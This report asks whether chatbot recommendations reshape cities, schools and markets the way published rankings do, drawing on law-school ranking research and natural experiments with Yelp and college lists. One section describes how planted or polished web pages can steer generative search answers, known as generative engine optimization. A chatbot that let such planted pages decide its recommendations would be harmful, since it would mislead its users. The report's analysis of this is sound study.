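# Do chatbot recommendations behave like published rankings? Evidence on cities, jobs and products

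## How rankings and chatbot recommendations work

A published ranking orders things of one kind, such as universities, cities or washing machines, from best to worst. Social scientists have long studied how people and institutions respond to rankings. Applicants follow them, and the ranked institutions adjust to them and sometimes cheat. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini now give comparable judgments to very large numbers of people. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The quality of their recommendations is a separate question from whether those recommendations change cities, occupations and markets as published rankings do.

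### One question, two kinds of answer

An American deciding where to move can look up the yearly Best Places to Live list from U.S. News & World Report. *U.S. News Announces the 2026-2027 Best Places to Live Rankings* (2026) lists Carmel, a suburb of Indianapolis, first, its neighbour Fishers second and Flower Mound, near Dallas, third. Every reader sees the same cities in the same order until the next edition. The publisher also outlines its method. It judges each city on value, quality of life, desirability and job market, and weights the four with the help of a survey of thousands of Americans. Much of the data comes from government bodies, including the Census Bureau and the FBI.

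Lists of this kind usually rest on a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. Changing the weights can change the winner even if the scores stay the same. Suppose city A scores 8 for value and 5 for jobs, while city B scores 5 and 9. With a weight of 0.6 on value and 0.4 on jobs, A wins by 6.8 to 6.6. With equal weights, B wins by 7 to 6.5. Publishers do change their weights. U.S. News & World Report's *U.S. News Releases the 2024-2025 Best Places to Live Rankings* announced more weight for value and the job market, citing rising living costs and worries about careers.

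ChatGPT and Gemini write a new reply each time someone asks a question, and only that person sees it. Asking the same question again may bring up different cities, and a user who has mentioned a small child or a dislike of heat will probably get a reply that takes this into account. The chatbot usually gives reasons for its recommendations, but they don't show how it chose among the options. *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares how Amazon and a language model handle a request for an ergonomic gaming chair. Amazon's order largely reflects sales, reviews and paid placement, whereas the model's answer stresses lumbar support and long-term comfort. A shopper can check whether the chair supports the lower back, but not why the model recommended it over the many others that do the same.

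Like a chatbot's recommendations, a published list can be partly secret and partly personal. Livability's *Top 100 Best Places To Live*, another American city list, keeps its exact weights secret and sometimes changes them from one year to the next. Livability also lets readers build a personal list by setting their own priorities among its eight categories of data. A language model can also be used to produce a fixed, public list. Researchers have used models to give occupations an AI exposure score, which estimates how far AI could do or change an occupation's tasks but does not forecast job losses. Once the researchers publish the table of scores, it is as public and fixed as a magazine ranking.

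### Terms from the study of rankings

*Reactivity* means people change their behaviour because someone is measuring or evaluating them. For example, a restaurant might scrub its kitchen the day before an inspection.

*Commensuration* means turning different qualities into amounts on a common scale. For example, a ranking might combine a city's house prices, crime and supply of jobs into a single score of 74 out of 100. People can then say that one city is "three points better" than another, which they could not say from house prices and crime separately.

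*Gaming* means improving one's measured position without improving the quality it is meant to reflect, as when a hotel writes its own five-star reviews.

The fourth term, *self-fulfilling prophecy*, has two versions, which call for different evidence. The sociologist Robert K. Merton introduced the term in 1948 for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. In his example, depositors hear that a sound bank is about to fail, so they all withdraw their money and it fails. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, sociologists who studied how American law schools responded to being ranked, used the term more widely in 2007. In their version, the first judgment need not be false, as long as people's reactions to a measure confirm the expectations built into it or bring conduct into line with it. For example, a list might put one of two nearly equal suburbs slightly ahead. If professionals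 move there and shops and clinics follow, that suburb could really be ahead by the next edition. From here on, this report uses the term in the wider sense, for a judgment that brings about or strengthens the state of affairs it describes.

The wider version is easier to satisfy, so it is also easier to claim without proof. If Carmel grows next year, the growth does not show that the ranking caused it. Carmel may be a good place to live, and people might have moved there without the ranking. To find out whether a list influences people or is merely accurate, a researcher has to compare places or products that differ in rank but are nearly equal in quality, or change the list and watch what follows.

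### How a name gets into an answer

A city or brand can appear in a chatbot's answer because of associations the model learned in training or because of web pages the system fetches when the user asks.

In training, a developer runs a large collection of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. If many passages in the collection praise Austin as a place for young engineers, "Austin" becomes a likely continuation of a sentence on that subject. When the model answers a question, it assigns probabilities to possible next words rather than looking up a table of cities. It usually picks each word at random according to those probabilities, which is one reason the same question can produce different names.

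This route responds slowly to events because the model's internal numbers don't change between rounds of training. A town that builds a library this spring gains nothing from it until the developer has gathered newer text, trained on it and released the result. But changes can also be abrupt, because a company can switch the model behind its app overnight. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 Google left free Gemini accounts with only its Flash-Lite model and withdrew two others. For reasons unrelated to any city, this also removed whatever associations the withdrawn models had learned.

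The second route is *retrieval*, the step in which a system fetches pages to use in its answer. A system that retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, as ChatGPT search and Google's AI Overviews do, is called *generative search*. Wen and colleagues break the process into stages. A search engine has already crawled the web and built an index. When a question arrives, the system first matches it against the index with something quick, such as shared keywords, to get a manageable set of candidates. It then orders the candidates by a finer measure of relevance. A common one turns the question and each page into long lists of numbers, *q* and *d*, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

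similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

A value closer to 1 means the page is closer in topic to the question. The system adds the *k* pages with the highest values to the language model's input, and the model then writes its answer.

Because *k* is small, a new page only has to displace one of the few pages that the model will read, rather than outweigh everything on the web about a subject. Wen and colleagues argue that small changes in retrieval can therefore redirect answers at scale. In their example, a traveller asks for the best things to do in Los Angeles and gets the French dip sandwich as a top recommendation, because several planted or polished pages among those retrieved promote it. This practice of shaping web content so that generative search retrieves, cites or recommends it is called *generative engine optimization* (GEO).

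Retrieval can also pick up new information quickly, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. If a search engine's crawler visits a site often, a new page there can enter the index and appear in an answer within hours. Site owners can also keep their pages out of answers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining GEO* that OpenAI leaves a site out of ChatGPT's search summaries if the site blocks OpenAI's crawler, and that Google's generative features consider only pages that are in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet. Google uses its core ranking systems to fetch those pages, so its generated answers depend partly on how it ranks search results.

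In practice the two routes mix, because the model often writes the search queries itself. Tomek Rudzki of the analytics firm Peec AI studied 5 million such queries from April 2026 and found that ChatGPT made 2.1 searches per prompt on average and added the word "best" to about 15% of its queries. The consultant Suganthan Mohanadasan looked at 27 ChatGPT conversations in July and found that in 21 of them the first search named a brand the user hadn't typed. Brands named in the queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. Rijo reports both sets of figures. Mohanadasan's sample is small, and the comparison can't show whether the search helped the brand or the model favoured the brand from the outset and searched for it for that reason. If the model already favoured the brand, fresh web pages have less influence than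 the mechanics of retrieval suggest, because what the model learned in training determines what it searches for.

### How many people ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to Rijo. AI Mode, the conversational mode in Google's search engine, had more than 1 billion monthly users by July, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

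These totals are not directly comparable. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, because someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly total but only some weekly ones. The analytics firm Sensor Tower used one method for all the apps in May and estimated about 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and 662 million for Gemini, when Google was announcing 900 million. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares the estimates. The ChatGPT figure may also include duplicates. OpenAI counted logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so a person with two accounts, or one who used a phone and a laptop without logging in, could be counted twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a footnote describing this method in a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere.

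Even an accurate count of chatbot users would not show how many ask for recommendations rather than help with an email. Surveys give a somewhat better indication. Wen and colleagues cite a 2025 poll in which 60% of 1,437 American adults used AI to find information at least some of the time, and a Salesforce survey in which 39% of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries used it to find products and for related tasks. Retrieval is becoming more important to this use. OpenAI reported in 2026 that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year.

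The audience is also divided among chatbots. Comscore, which measures media audiences, estimated that ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo notes that Comscore disclosed neither the size of its panels nor a margin of error. If the direction is right, there are now at least two large sources of advice where one recently dominated, each running several models at once.

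### Five conditions

Five conditions must hold for chatbot recommendations to affect the world the way a published ranking does. This list is a synthesis of the research on rankings, and another reader of that research might divide the conditions differently.

1. The list is stable. No chatbot keeps a list, so the thing to check is the *visibility share*, the fraction of repeated runs of a question in which a given brand, place or page appears. The condition fails if the names that lead in one large batch of runs sink in the next, with no change in the model or the web to account for it.

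2. The ranked can see it. Published lists meet this condition without effort. The City of Fishers announced its second place among more than 850 cities, and City of Centennial's *Centennial Named One of the 250 Best Places to Live* (2026) advertises a spot in the top 250 and recalls the Colorado city's 154th place of the year before. A chatbot sends no such notice. Firms such as Profound, Peec AI and Semrush fill the gap by running fixed sets of questions and logging who comes up, and HubSpot sells a tool of this type for $50 a month, as Rijo reports. The condition fails if standing on the vendors' questions has little to do with what real users get.

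3. Audiences act on it. The condition fails if people who receive a recommendation end up choosing the same things as similar people who did not.

4. The ranked adapt. They may improve what they offer, or they may resort to gaming. Either counts. The condition fails if cities and firms learn their standing and carry on exactly as before.

5. The changes feed into the next list. Through retrieval this could take hours, and through training it would take until a later model. The condition fails if all the adaptation leaves later answers where they were.

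A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so measuring how often it recommends a city takes many replies. Suppose a model names Raleigh in 40% of its replies about where to move. Someone who asks the question 100 times will usually find a share between about 30% and 50%. A consultant who asks it five times in March and five times in April can't reliably distinguish a decline from chance. To get around this variation, researchers sometimes use a *forced-choice comparison*, a prompt that makes the model name one of two options and nothing else. With enough pairs, they can rank all the cities. That ranking may be stable, but ordinary users may never see it.

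Some parts of the loop can also run without the others. If enough families move to a recommended suburb, its schools and shops may improve even if the town hall does nothing, so not every self-fulfilling prophecy needs the second and fourth conditions. Firms may also spend heavily on their standing with chatbots because they believe that customers follow the advice, whether or not customers do. Such spending is therefore evidence for the fourth condition but very weak evidence for the third.

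### The case that chatbots are not rankings at all

When a school drops ten places in a magazine ranking, part of the damage comes from each applicant knowing that other applicants and employers have read the same list, since a degree is worth more when other people think well of it. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, and the next person may get a different one. Good advice about where to live should also differ between a retired teacher and a young welder. On this view, a chatbot is more like a well-travelled friend than a magazine. People have always taken advice from friends, and cities do not seem to have reorganised themselves in response.

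Friends give varied advice because they have lived in different places and made different mistakes, but everyone who asks the same model gets an answer drawn from the same set of probabilities. If Raleigh comes up in 40% of replies and an equally suitable city in 10%, then out of a million people who ask, about 400,000 see Raleigh and about 100,000 see the other city, however random each reply looks. Private, varying answers can therefore consistently favor some options without anyone seeing the pattern directly.

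Personalization is a stronger reason than randomness to doubt that chatbot recommendations have the effects of rankings. Random variation averages out over many users, so a chatbot's overall preference for some options remains. If that preference disappears once users describe their budgets and families, cities have no shared standing to compete for. The strength of this objection probably also depends on what people are choosing. It is strongest for universities and other goods valued partly for what other people think of them, because a private list can't give them public standing as a published ranking can. It is much weaker for an office chair, because the buyer doesn't need to know that anyone else got the same recommendation, and the manufacturer gains the sale either way.

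## What law schools did when they were ranked

Legal education is the field where published rankings should be most likely to change what they measure, because employers judge young lawyers partly by the name of their school. U.S. News & World Report, which also publishes the Best Places to Live list, has ranked American law schools every year since 1990, and no competing list is nearly as influential.

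The main study of that ranking began with Espeland looking for a measure so recent that people with long careers could still describe the years before it, as she, Ossandón and Sauder explain in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (2021). For their 2007 paper, *Rankings and Reactivity*, she and Sauder carried out 136 open-ended interviews, 66 in a first wave and 70 in a second, with people from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited law schools in the United States. People answered in their own words, so they could bring up effects that the interviewer had not thought to ask about.

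Interviews like these are good evidence of how rankings influence schools. If a dean explains that she moved scholarship money to applicants with high test scores because test scores count in the ranking, she has described both an action and her reason for it. But she can't say how much money moved across all 190 schools, or prove that she would have kept the old policy without the ranking. She may also be using the ranking as an excuse for an unpopular decision. Some schools praised the project but refused to take part, so the sample may lean towards people with complaints.

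### What the formula counted

At the time of the study, U.S. News gave reputation 40% of the weight, admissions selectivity 25%, job placement 20% and faculty resources 15%. Selectivity depended mostly on undergraduate grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores, which range from 120 to 180. Placement included the share of graduates who passed the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers.

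U.S. News measured reputation with two surveys, one of lawyers and judges and one of academics. The academic survey carried more weight, making up 25% of the total score. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of the U.S. News Law School Academic Reputation Scores* (Jones, 2013), U.S. News sent it each year to four people at every accredited school: the dean, the associate dean for academic affairs, the chair of the appointments committee and the most recently tenured professor. Between 60 and 70% of them replied, rating competing schools from 1 ("marginal") to 5 ("outstanding").

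### How a rank comes true

Espeland and Sauder found four ways in which a rank could become accurate because people acted on it. One starts with applicants, who respond to differences too small to mean anything. The scores behind the ranking are tightly bunched, but the list puts neighboring schools a full place apart. In a 2006 article, *The Interplay Between Law School Rankings, Reputations, and Resource Allocation*, Stake looked at the scores behind the 2005 list. Any two schools between 39th and 102nd place were closer in score than the schools in 1st and 6th place. The 25 places between 58th and 83rd covered a smaller difference in score than the single place between Yale and Harvard at the top.

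Applicants can turn a gap in rank between near-equal schools into a real one. Espeland and Sauder report that two elite schools often admitted the same people, and that when the schools changed order in the ranking, the preference of students admitted to both switched too. A school that enrolls more of these students gets a higher median LSAT score, which helps it in the next ranking. This example comes closer to a test than most interview evidence because the schools were nearly equal and students' preference changed when the order did. But it is one pair of schools, and one of them could have changed its scholarship offers in the same year. Statistical studies of many schools also find that applicants respond to rank.

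Universities can have a similar effect through their budgets. Espeland and Sauder's interviewees described university leaders who considered rank when dividing money among their schools. A law school that rises and gets more money can then hire professors and offer scholarships that justify its higher rank. The interviews don't show how common this was. A university could also give extra money to a law school that is falling in the rankings, which would counteract the self-fulfilling prophecy.

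Schools also change to fit the formula. U.S. News applied the same weights to every school, including those that mainly train lawyers for public service, so a school with an unusual mission had to choose between that mission and its rank. Stake's admissions figures fit this account. Over seven years, the 25th-percentile LSAT score in a school's entering class rose by an average of 0.467 points a year, while the 75th-percentile score rose by 0.220. The gap shrank by about a quarter of a point each year, so students within a class became more alike on the test that counted most in admissions. Stake worries about who loses a place as a result. In his example, an applicant who scored 163 and partied through college beats one who scored 161, served as a soldier and then built a business.

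Stake concedes that a larger pool of applicants could also have raised scores. That would explain the rise better than the narrowing, since schools that wanted a high rank had a particular reason to raise scores at the bottom of the class. After the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, stopped collecting median scores, U.S. News switched to a combination of the top-quarter and bottom-quarter scores for its 2005 ranking.

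### Do reputations follow rank?

The fourth route is reputation. A professor in Oregon probably knows little about most law schools in Florida, but has seen their ranks. If she relies on those ranks when she fills in the survey, U.S. News counts its own earlier judgment as new evidence. Stake calls this an *echo effect*.

The law professor Richard Schmalbeck had looked for such an effect in *The Durability of Law School Reputation* (1998). He examined particular schools and found that their reputations among academics were stable and barely responded to rank. Stake used the rankings from 1990 to 2004 and came to a different answer. In one of his tests, *A* is a school's rank on academic reputation alone, *U* is its overall rank, and *t* is the year:

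*A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* + 1) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ [*A*(*t*) − *U*(*t*)]

The number *b*₁ is the share of the gap between reputation and overall rank that closes within a year. Stake estimated it at 0.102 for the years before 1997, so a school ranked 10th in reputation but 20th overall would slip about one place in reputation by the next survey. For the later years his estimate fell to 0.028, which he couldn't distinguish from zero.

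Stake had predicted that the echo would fade because reputations would come to match rank and then have little further to move. That would explain smaller movements, but not a smaller *b*₁, which measures movement as a share of the remaining gap. Survey error may partly explain the fall in *b*₁. When few people answer, some schools get a high score by luck that drops back the next year regardless of their rank, and in the equation this drop looks like a pull towards rank. Jones notes that U.S. News raised the number of people it polled at each school from two to four in 1995. A less noisy survey would have lowered *b*₁ at about the time that Stake saw it fall.

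Stake and Alexeev (2015), in *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, retested this with reputation scores from 1998 to 2013, using a statistical method designed for data in which each year's value depends heavily on the last. They again found that academics' opinions moved towards the overall score. The effect came mainly from the 96 schools that had never reached the top 40, whereas Stake's earlier article had found a stronger effect at the top. They could not detect it among the 52 schools that had reached the top 40, although they warn that their method is unreliable for so few schools. They suggest that by 1998 professors had settled views of the famous schools and relied on U.S. News for the rest.

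The effect they found is slow. A school would need to raise its overall score by about 17 points, roughly the typical spread between schools, to gain 0.1 on the five-point reputation scale by the following year. Over five years, they calculate, about 6 points would be enough. In the crowded middle of the list, a gain of 0.1 could move a school up five places.

Schmalbeck's and Stake's findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. Schmalbeck found that reputations hardly move from one year to the next, and Stake found that when they do move, they tend to move towards rank. A drift this small is easy to miss with a few schools and a few years of data. Jones, who followed 172 schools from 1998 to 2013, also concluded that rank tends to influence reputation, particularly when a school's rank stays above or below its reputation for years.

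Jones also found that more than 60% of the schools ended the period with a lower reputation score than they started with, and fewer than 20% ended with a higher one. The schools with the best scores lost the most. An echo can't explain this overall decline, because it should raise some schools as it lowers others. Jones thinks the rankings changed how academics judged competing schools. An obvious possibility is that some of them marked rivals down, though the scores alone can't be used to establish a motive. In an update that TaxProf Blog's *The U.S. News Law School Academic Reputation Scores, 1998-2022* (2023) summarises, Jones found that scores were still below their 1998 level after nearly 25 years.

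Stake and Alexeev's estimates suggest that a school's rank affected the opinions of lawyers and judges almost twice as much as those of academics. But the researchers found no evidence that employers changed starting salaries, or the share of graduates they hired, when a school's rank changed. People may repeat a ranking in a survey without acting on it when their own money is at stake.

### What the numbers made people notice

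The 2007 paper described two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration, which means measuring different things on a common scale. Before the rankings, a dean could describe a school as strong in tax law, good to its students and important to its state without implying that it was better or worse than a school a thousand miles away with a different purpose. Rankings compare both schools on the same scale and make the difference between them look exact.

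Espeland and Sauder argue that ranking changes what people pay attention to. A number is easy to remember and pass on, so it reaches trustees and alumni who would never read a description of the tax program. People stop noticing what the formula leaves out, such as the quality of teaching. Administrators begin to ask why a rival is three places ahead. In the 2021 interview, Espeland describes deans' anxiety that they could do everything well and still see their school fall because another school had improved its figures, perhaps by means they found repugnant.

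She also thinks the 2007 paper understated how much numbers help create what they measure. Law schools always had a loose pecking order, but none had an exact rank, such as 37th, until someone calculated one. ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings* reports on historical research that partly supports this view. The elite was in place long before 1990, and the rankings left the order largely intact but changed how schools ran themselves.

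### Money, work and gaming

The 2007 paper sorts the changes that interviewees described into three groups. Schools redistributed resources, staff redefined their work, and some schools gamed the rankings. *Rating the Rankings*, a shorter 2009 article by Espeland and Sauder, gives many of the details. Schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for people who might fill in the reputation survey. One dean admitted to throwing other schools' brochures straight into the recycling, but deans kept printing their own because none wanted to risk being the only one to stop. Many schools also shifted scholarships from students who needed money to students with high LSAT scores.

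Career office staff spent more time tracking down every graduate to ask about employment, which left less time for counselling students and talking to employers. Some felt torn when a student asked whether to accept a first offer or wait for a better one, because a student who accepted early would count as employed on the day the statistics were due. Staff who failed to improve the figures risked losing their jobs. Sauder recalled in 2021 that people who were good at managing numbers were taking over these posts.

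The examples of gaming mostly exploit the date or the boundary of a count:

- U.S. News calculated the ratio of students to faculty in the fall, so some schools encouraged or even required professors to take their leave in the spring.
- Part-time students did not count towards the LSAT figures, so some schools moved admitted students with low scores into part-time or night programs.
- One college, in the separate undergraduate ranking, offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 donation, to raise the share of alumni who gave.

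Stake lists many other possible tactics. A school could hire its own unemployed graduates shortly before the count, encourage people with no chance of admission to apply so that it could reject more applicants, or fill an annex with cheap books. He is describing what the formula rewarded, and his list doesn't show how many schools used each tactic. Henderson and Morris (2006) give firmer evidence for some tactics in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, where they found that two known strategies for raising a school's median score appeared to work.

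The echo effect makes such a trick more valuable. Stake and Alexeev imagine a school that admits a smaller class for one year, which raises its median LSAT score from 160 to 164. Its rank rises and attracts stronger applicants, so the next year the school can return to its old size and keep part of the gain. Schools as a group gain nothing from these tricks, because the number of applicants with high scores stays the same and one school can rise only if another falls.

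### The boycott and the new formula

Educators disliked the rankings from the start, but their resistance achieved little. In 2007, 12 colleges refused to fill in the undergraduate reputation survey and 19 liberal arts colleges pledged not to use the rankings in their advertising, but U.S. News kept publishing them. Espeland argues that resistance had little effect because deans could not control applicants' decisions. Applicants kept reading the list, and their choices changed schools' test scores, which changed the next list. In 2021, she and Sauder told deans that they saw no sign of serious disruption to the rankings.

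It came the following year. In November 2022 Yale's law school, which had held first place since 1990, announced that it would stop giving U.S. News its data. Harvard followed the same day, and dozens of other schools joined over the next few months. They objected, among other things, that the formula penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers and for giving aid to students in need. U.S. News went on ranking the schools that had left, using public data, and rewrote the formula. Tobin (2024), in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, lists the new weights, and the shift is large:

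| Component | Weight at the time of the 2007 study | Weight in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity: LSAT, grades, acceptance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Employment and bar passage | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and other resources | 15% | 7% |

The boycott failed to end the ranking, but it probably did more to change the formula than years of criticism had. The new formula also gives less weight to the measures in which Stake found signs of an echo. These were both reputation surveys, LSAT scores and undergraduate grades, which together made up 62.5% of the old formula and make up 34% of the new one. But employment ten months after graduation now counts for 33%, and Stake had singled out employment as a figure that schools could manipulate by hiring their own graduates.

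The order became much less stable. From 1990 to 2022, the same 14 schools held the top 14 places with three tiny exceptions, and lawyers called them the "T14". After the method changed, Stuart Benjamin, a law professor at Duke, declared on TaxProf Blog that the T14 was dead. Tobin points to schools that moved more than 15 places in a single year. Legal education can't have changed that much in that time. He doubts the new weights are better founded than other possible weights, and he illustrated this by inventing a "Tax Prof's Rankings" with his own.

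The new formula also made some schools' overall ranks differ more from their reputations, which allows a new test of the echo effect. In the 2025-26 edition, according to TaxProf Blog, Harvard tied for first place among academics but came 6th overall. Columbia was 4th among academics and 10th overall, and Berkeley was 6th and 13th. If professors still took their opinions from the list, these gaps should close slowly. Even at the 0.102 that Stake estimated for the early years, a seven-place gap would lower a school's reputation by less than one place per year, so it will take several more editions to distinguish a slow echo from no echo.

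Applicants may already have stopped following yearly changes in the rankings. In *Make Law School Rankings Great Again*, Lat describes how law professors Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan compared a decade of U.S. News rankings with rankings they built from the enrolment choices of students with the best grades and LSAT scores. Frye and Ryan conclude that a change in a school's rank is now at best weakly related to the choices students make the next year. If they are right, schools have been working to improve a number that matters less and less to the people it was meant to attract. But applicants who ignore yearly changes may still prefer the 14 schools that headed the list for three decades, and a comparison of yearly changes can't detect that preference.

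## Natural and controlled experiments on published lists

Interviews with law school deans could not separate the effect of a fall in rank from that of a fall in quality. Economists and sociologists have found cases in which rank changes but quality doesn't, because of how publishers calculate, round and print their lists. A few researchers have built small markets in which they controlled what the list showed.

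### College applicants

U.S. News & World Report ranked Bryn Mawr, a women's college in Pennsylvania, 5th among liberal arts colleges in 1989 and 23rd in 1990. Colleges rarely decline that fast, but the magazine changes its method from time to time, so a college can move a long way without becoming better or worse. Monks and Ehrenberg (1999), in *The Impact of U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, asked whether applicants respond to such movements anyway. They followed 30 selective private institutions, from Amherst to Yale, through 11 entering classes, and related each year's admissions to the rank that the magazine had published the autumn before. For the share of applicants that a college admitted, their equation amounts to:

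admission rate = college's own baseline + effect of the year + effect of endowment + 0.399 × rank

Because every college has its own baseline, the equation compares each college only with itself in other years. The year effect accounts for anything that affected all 30 colleges at once, such as a small generation of school leavers. The estimate for the last term implies that a college that fell ten places admitted about 4 percentage points more of its applicants, and that the share of admitted students who enrolled fell by about 1.7 percentage points. Average scores on the SAT, the main admissions test, also fell, but mostly near the top of the list. On the curve that Monks and Ehrenberg fitted, dropping from 1st to 2nd lowered the average score by about 2.5 points, and the effect had disappeared by about 16th place.

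Colleges that fell also cut their prices, but not their published tuition. A ten-place drop reduced what students on financial aid paid by about 4%, because colleges gave them larger grants. Monks and Ehrenberg suspect that a lower published price would have drawn attention to the decline. Monks summed up the results for Education Week (2000): "We do not find huge effects, but we find a consistent story."

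Monks and Ehrenberg had one chance to check their estimates against a new case. Cornell, where Ehrenberg taught, rose from 14th to 6th in the autumn of 1998, just after their data ended. The estimates implied an admission rate about 3 percentage points lower, an enrolment rate 1 point higher and SAT scores 8 points higher. A senior administrator told them that the real changes were at least that large. This is a lenient test, because it covers only one university, which had been working on its rank at the time. A harder problem is that the magazine's formula included admission rates, enrolment rates and test scores, so these outcomes affect rank as well as being affected by it. Using the previous year's rank reduces this problem, but Monks and Ehrenberg say they could not test whether it solved it.

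Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, took the same approach to law schools, with data from 1996 to 2003. At the time, U.S. News numbered the top 50 schools and listed the rest alphabetically within three lower tiers. Among the numbered schools, a rise of one place brought roughly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or more by 0.13 percentage points and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points.

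The University of Wisconsin's law school shows both the effect and how easy it is to exaggerate. The school fell from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 ranking, and applications dropped nearly 20% the next year, from 1,915 to 1,536. But applications to top-tier schools were falling by an average of 9% at the time, which would account for about 170 of the loss and leave roughly 210 for the fall in rank. At 19 applications per place, a 20-place drop should have reduced applications by about 380.

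Sauder and Lancaster also found that the applicants' response fed into later rankings. Each extra percentage point of applicants with high LSAT scores improved a school's later rank by about 0.47 places. They describe a spiral, in which a school that slips by chance attracts weaker applicants and slips again. By their estimates, this effect is small. A rise of one place adds 0.13 percentage points of strong applicants, which improves the school's later rank by about 0.06 places (0.13 × 0.47). A school that rose ten places by luck would gain a little over half a place from its better applicants. Other routes, such as reputation and university budgets, could add to this, but the admissions figures alone don't support the deans' fear of falling without end.

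The larger weakness is that a school's baseline accounts only for what stays the same about it. Suppose a school loses several well-known professors, and both its rank and its applications drop as a result. The lower rank would then appear to have caused the drop in applications. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) avoids this problem by using the history of the undergraduate list. The magazine sometimes listed colleges alphabetically instead of printing their ranks, though readers could, with effort, have worked out the order from the published data. A rise of one place increased applications by about 1% when the magazine printed the ranks, but had no effect when it listed colleges alphabetically.

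If real changes in quality were driving both rank and applications, applicants should have responded to the hidden order as well. They did not, which is the best evidence here that the printed number itself affects applications. The size of the effect also fits the law school estimate, since 19 applications were almost exactly 1% of Wisconsin's total before its fall.

### Restaurants and half-stars

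Customers on the review website Yelp rate restaurants from one to five stars, and Yelp shows the average rounded to the nearest half-star. This creates thousands of natural experiments, because restaurants with nearly the same average can have displayed ratings half a star apart.

A restaurant with 50 reviews and 187 stars in all has an average of 187 ÷ 50 = 3.74, which Yelp rounds to 3.5 stars. If one customer had been in a better mood and given four stars instead of three, the average would be 188 ÷ 50 = 3.76, which Yelp rounds to 4 stars. The cooking and the other 49 reviews would be the same, but people searching for dinner would see an extra half star.

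With many restaurants near the line, a researcher can measure what the extra half-star is worth. The method is called *regression discontinuity*. It fits a smooth trend of sales against the exact average on each side of 3.75, and then measures the gap between the two trends where they meet the line:

sales = smooth trend in the exact average + *J* × (1 if the average is 3.75 or more, otherwise 0)

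The smooth trend accounts for better restaurants selling more. Quality doesn't change abruptly at 3.75, so the jump *J* in sales there must come from the displayed rating. If sales approach $1,000,000 a year as the rating rises to 3.75 and start at $1,035,000 just above it, the extra half-star raises sales by 3.5%.

Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, applied this method to the sales that restaurants reported to the Washington State Department of Revenue. An extra star raised revenue by 5 to 9%, so an extra half-star would raise it by 2.5 to 4.5%. Only independent restaurants showed the effect, presumably because people already know what a chain will serve. Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder used the same method on 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 148,000 reviews. Moving from 3 to 3.5 stars raised a restaurant's chance of selling out at prime dining times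 from 13% to 34%.

That sounds like a far bigger effect than Luca's, but a restaurant that is usually two tables short of full needs only a few more customers to sell out, and they add little to its annual revenue. Diners in the San Francisco Bay Area may also have used Yelp more than diners in Washington State.

The method would fail if owners could raise their own ratings above 3.75. An owner at 3.74 has a good reason to ask a relative for a five-star review. Restaurants just above 3.75 would then be more likely to have owners who do this, and those owners might be better at business in other ways too. Anderson and Magruder looked for this kind of manipulation and found none that would explain their result.

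Ratings can also change which restaurants exist. Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022), in *Social learning and local consumption amenities*, used regression discontinuity to show that low Yelp ratings make restaurants more likely to close, especially in neighbourhoods where many people use the site. In their simulations, these closures eventually raise average restaurant quality, as measured by Yelp, by about a tenth of a star, even if no individual restaurant improves.

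### Songs in eight worlds

All these studies observe only one history, so they can't show what would have happened in the 1990s if Bryn Mawr had stayed in 5th place. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by creating several histories at once. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a site for teenagers. People could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

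The site assigned each visitor at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds", and each visitor saw only the counts from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers used a song's share of downloads in the independent condition to measure its quality, meaning only how much these listeners liked it when they couldn't see anyone else's choice.

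The experiment measured inequality, or how unevenly downloads were distributed among songs, and unpredictability, or how much a song's share of downloads differed between worlds. If a song took 5% of downloads in one world and 1% in another, the difference was 4 percentage points. The researchers averaged these differences over all 28 pairs of worlds, then over all 48 songs. For comparison, they randomly split the independent listeners into two groups and calculated the same difference between them.

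Visible download counts made the songs' success more unequal and less predictable. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among independent listeners. Different songs became hits in different worlds, although every world had the same songs and the same sort of audience. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

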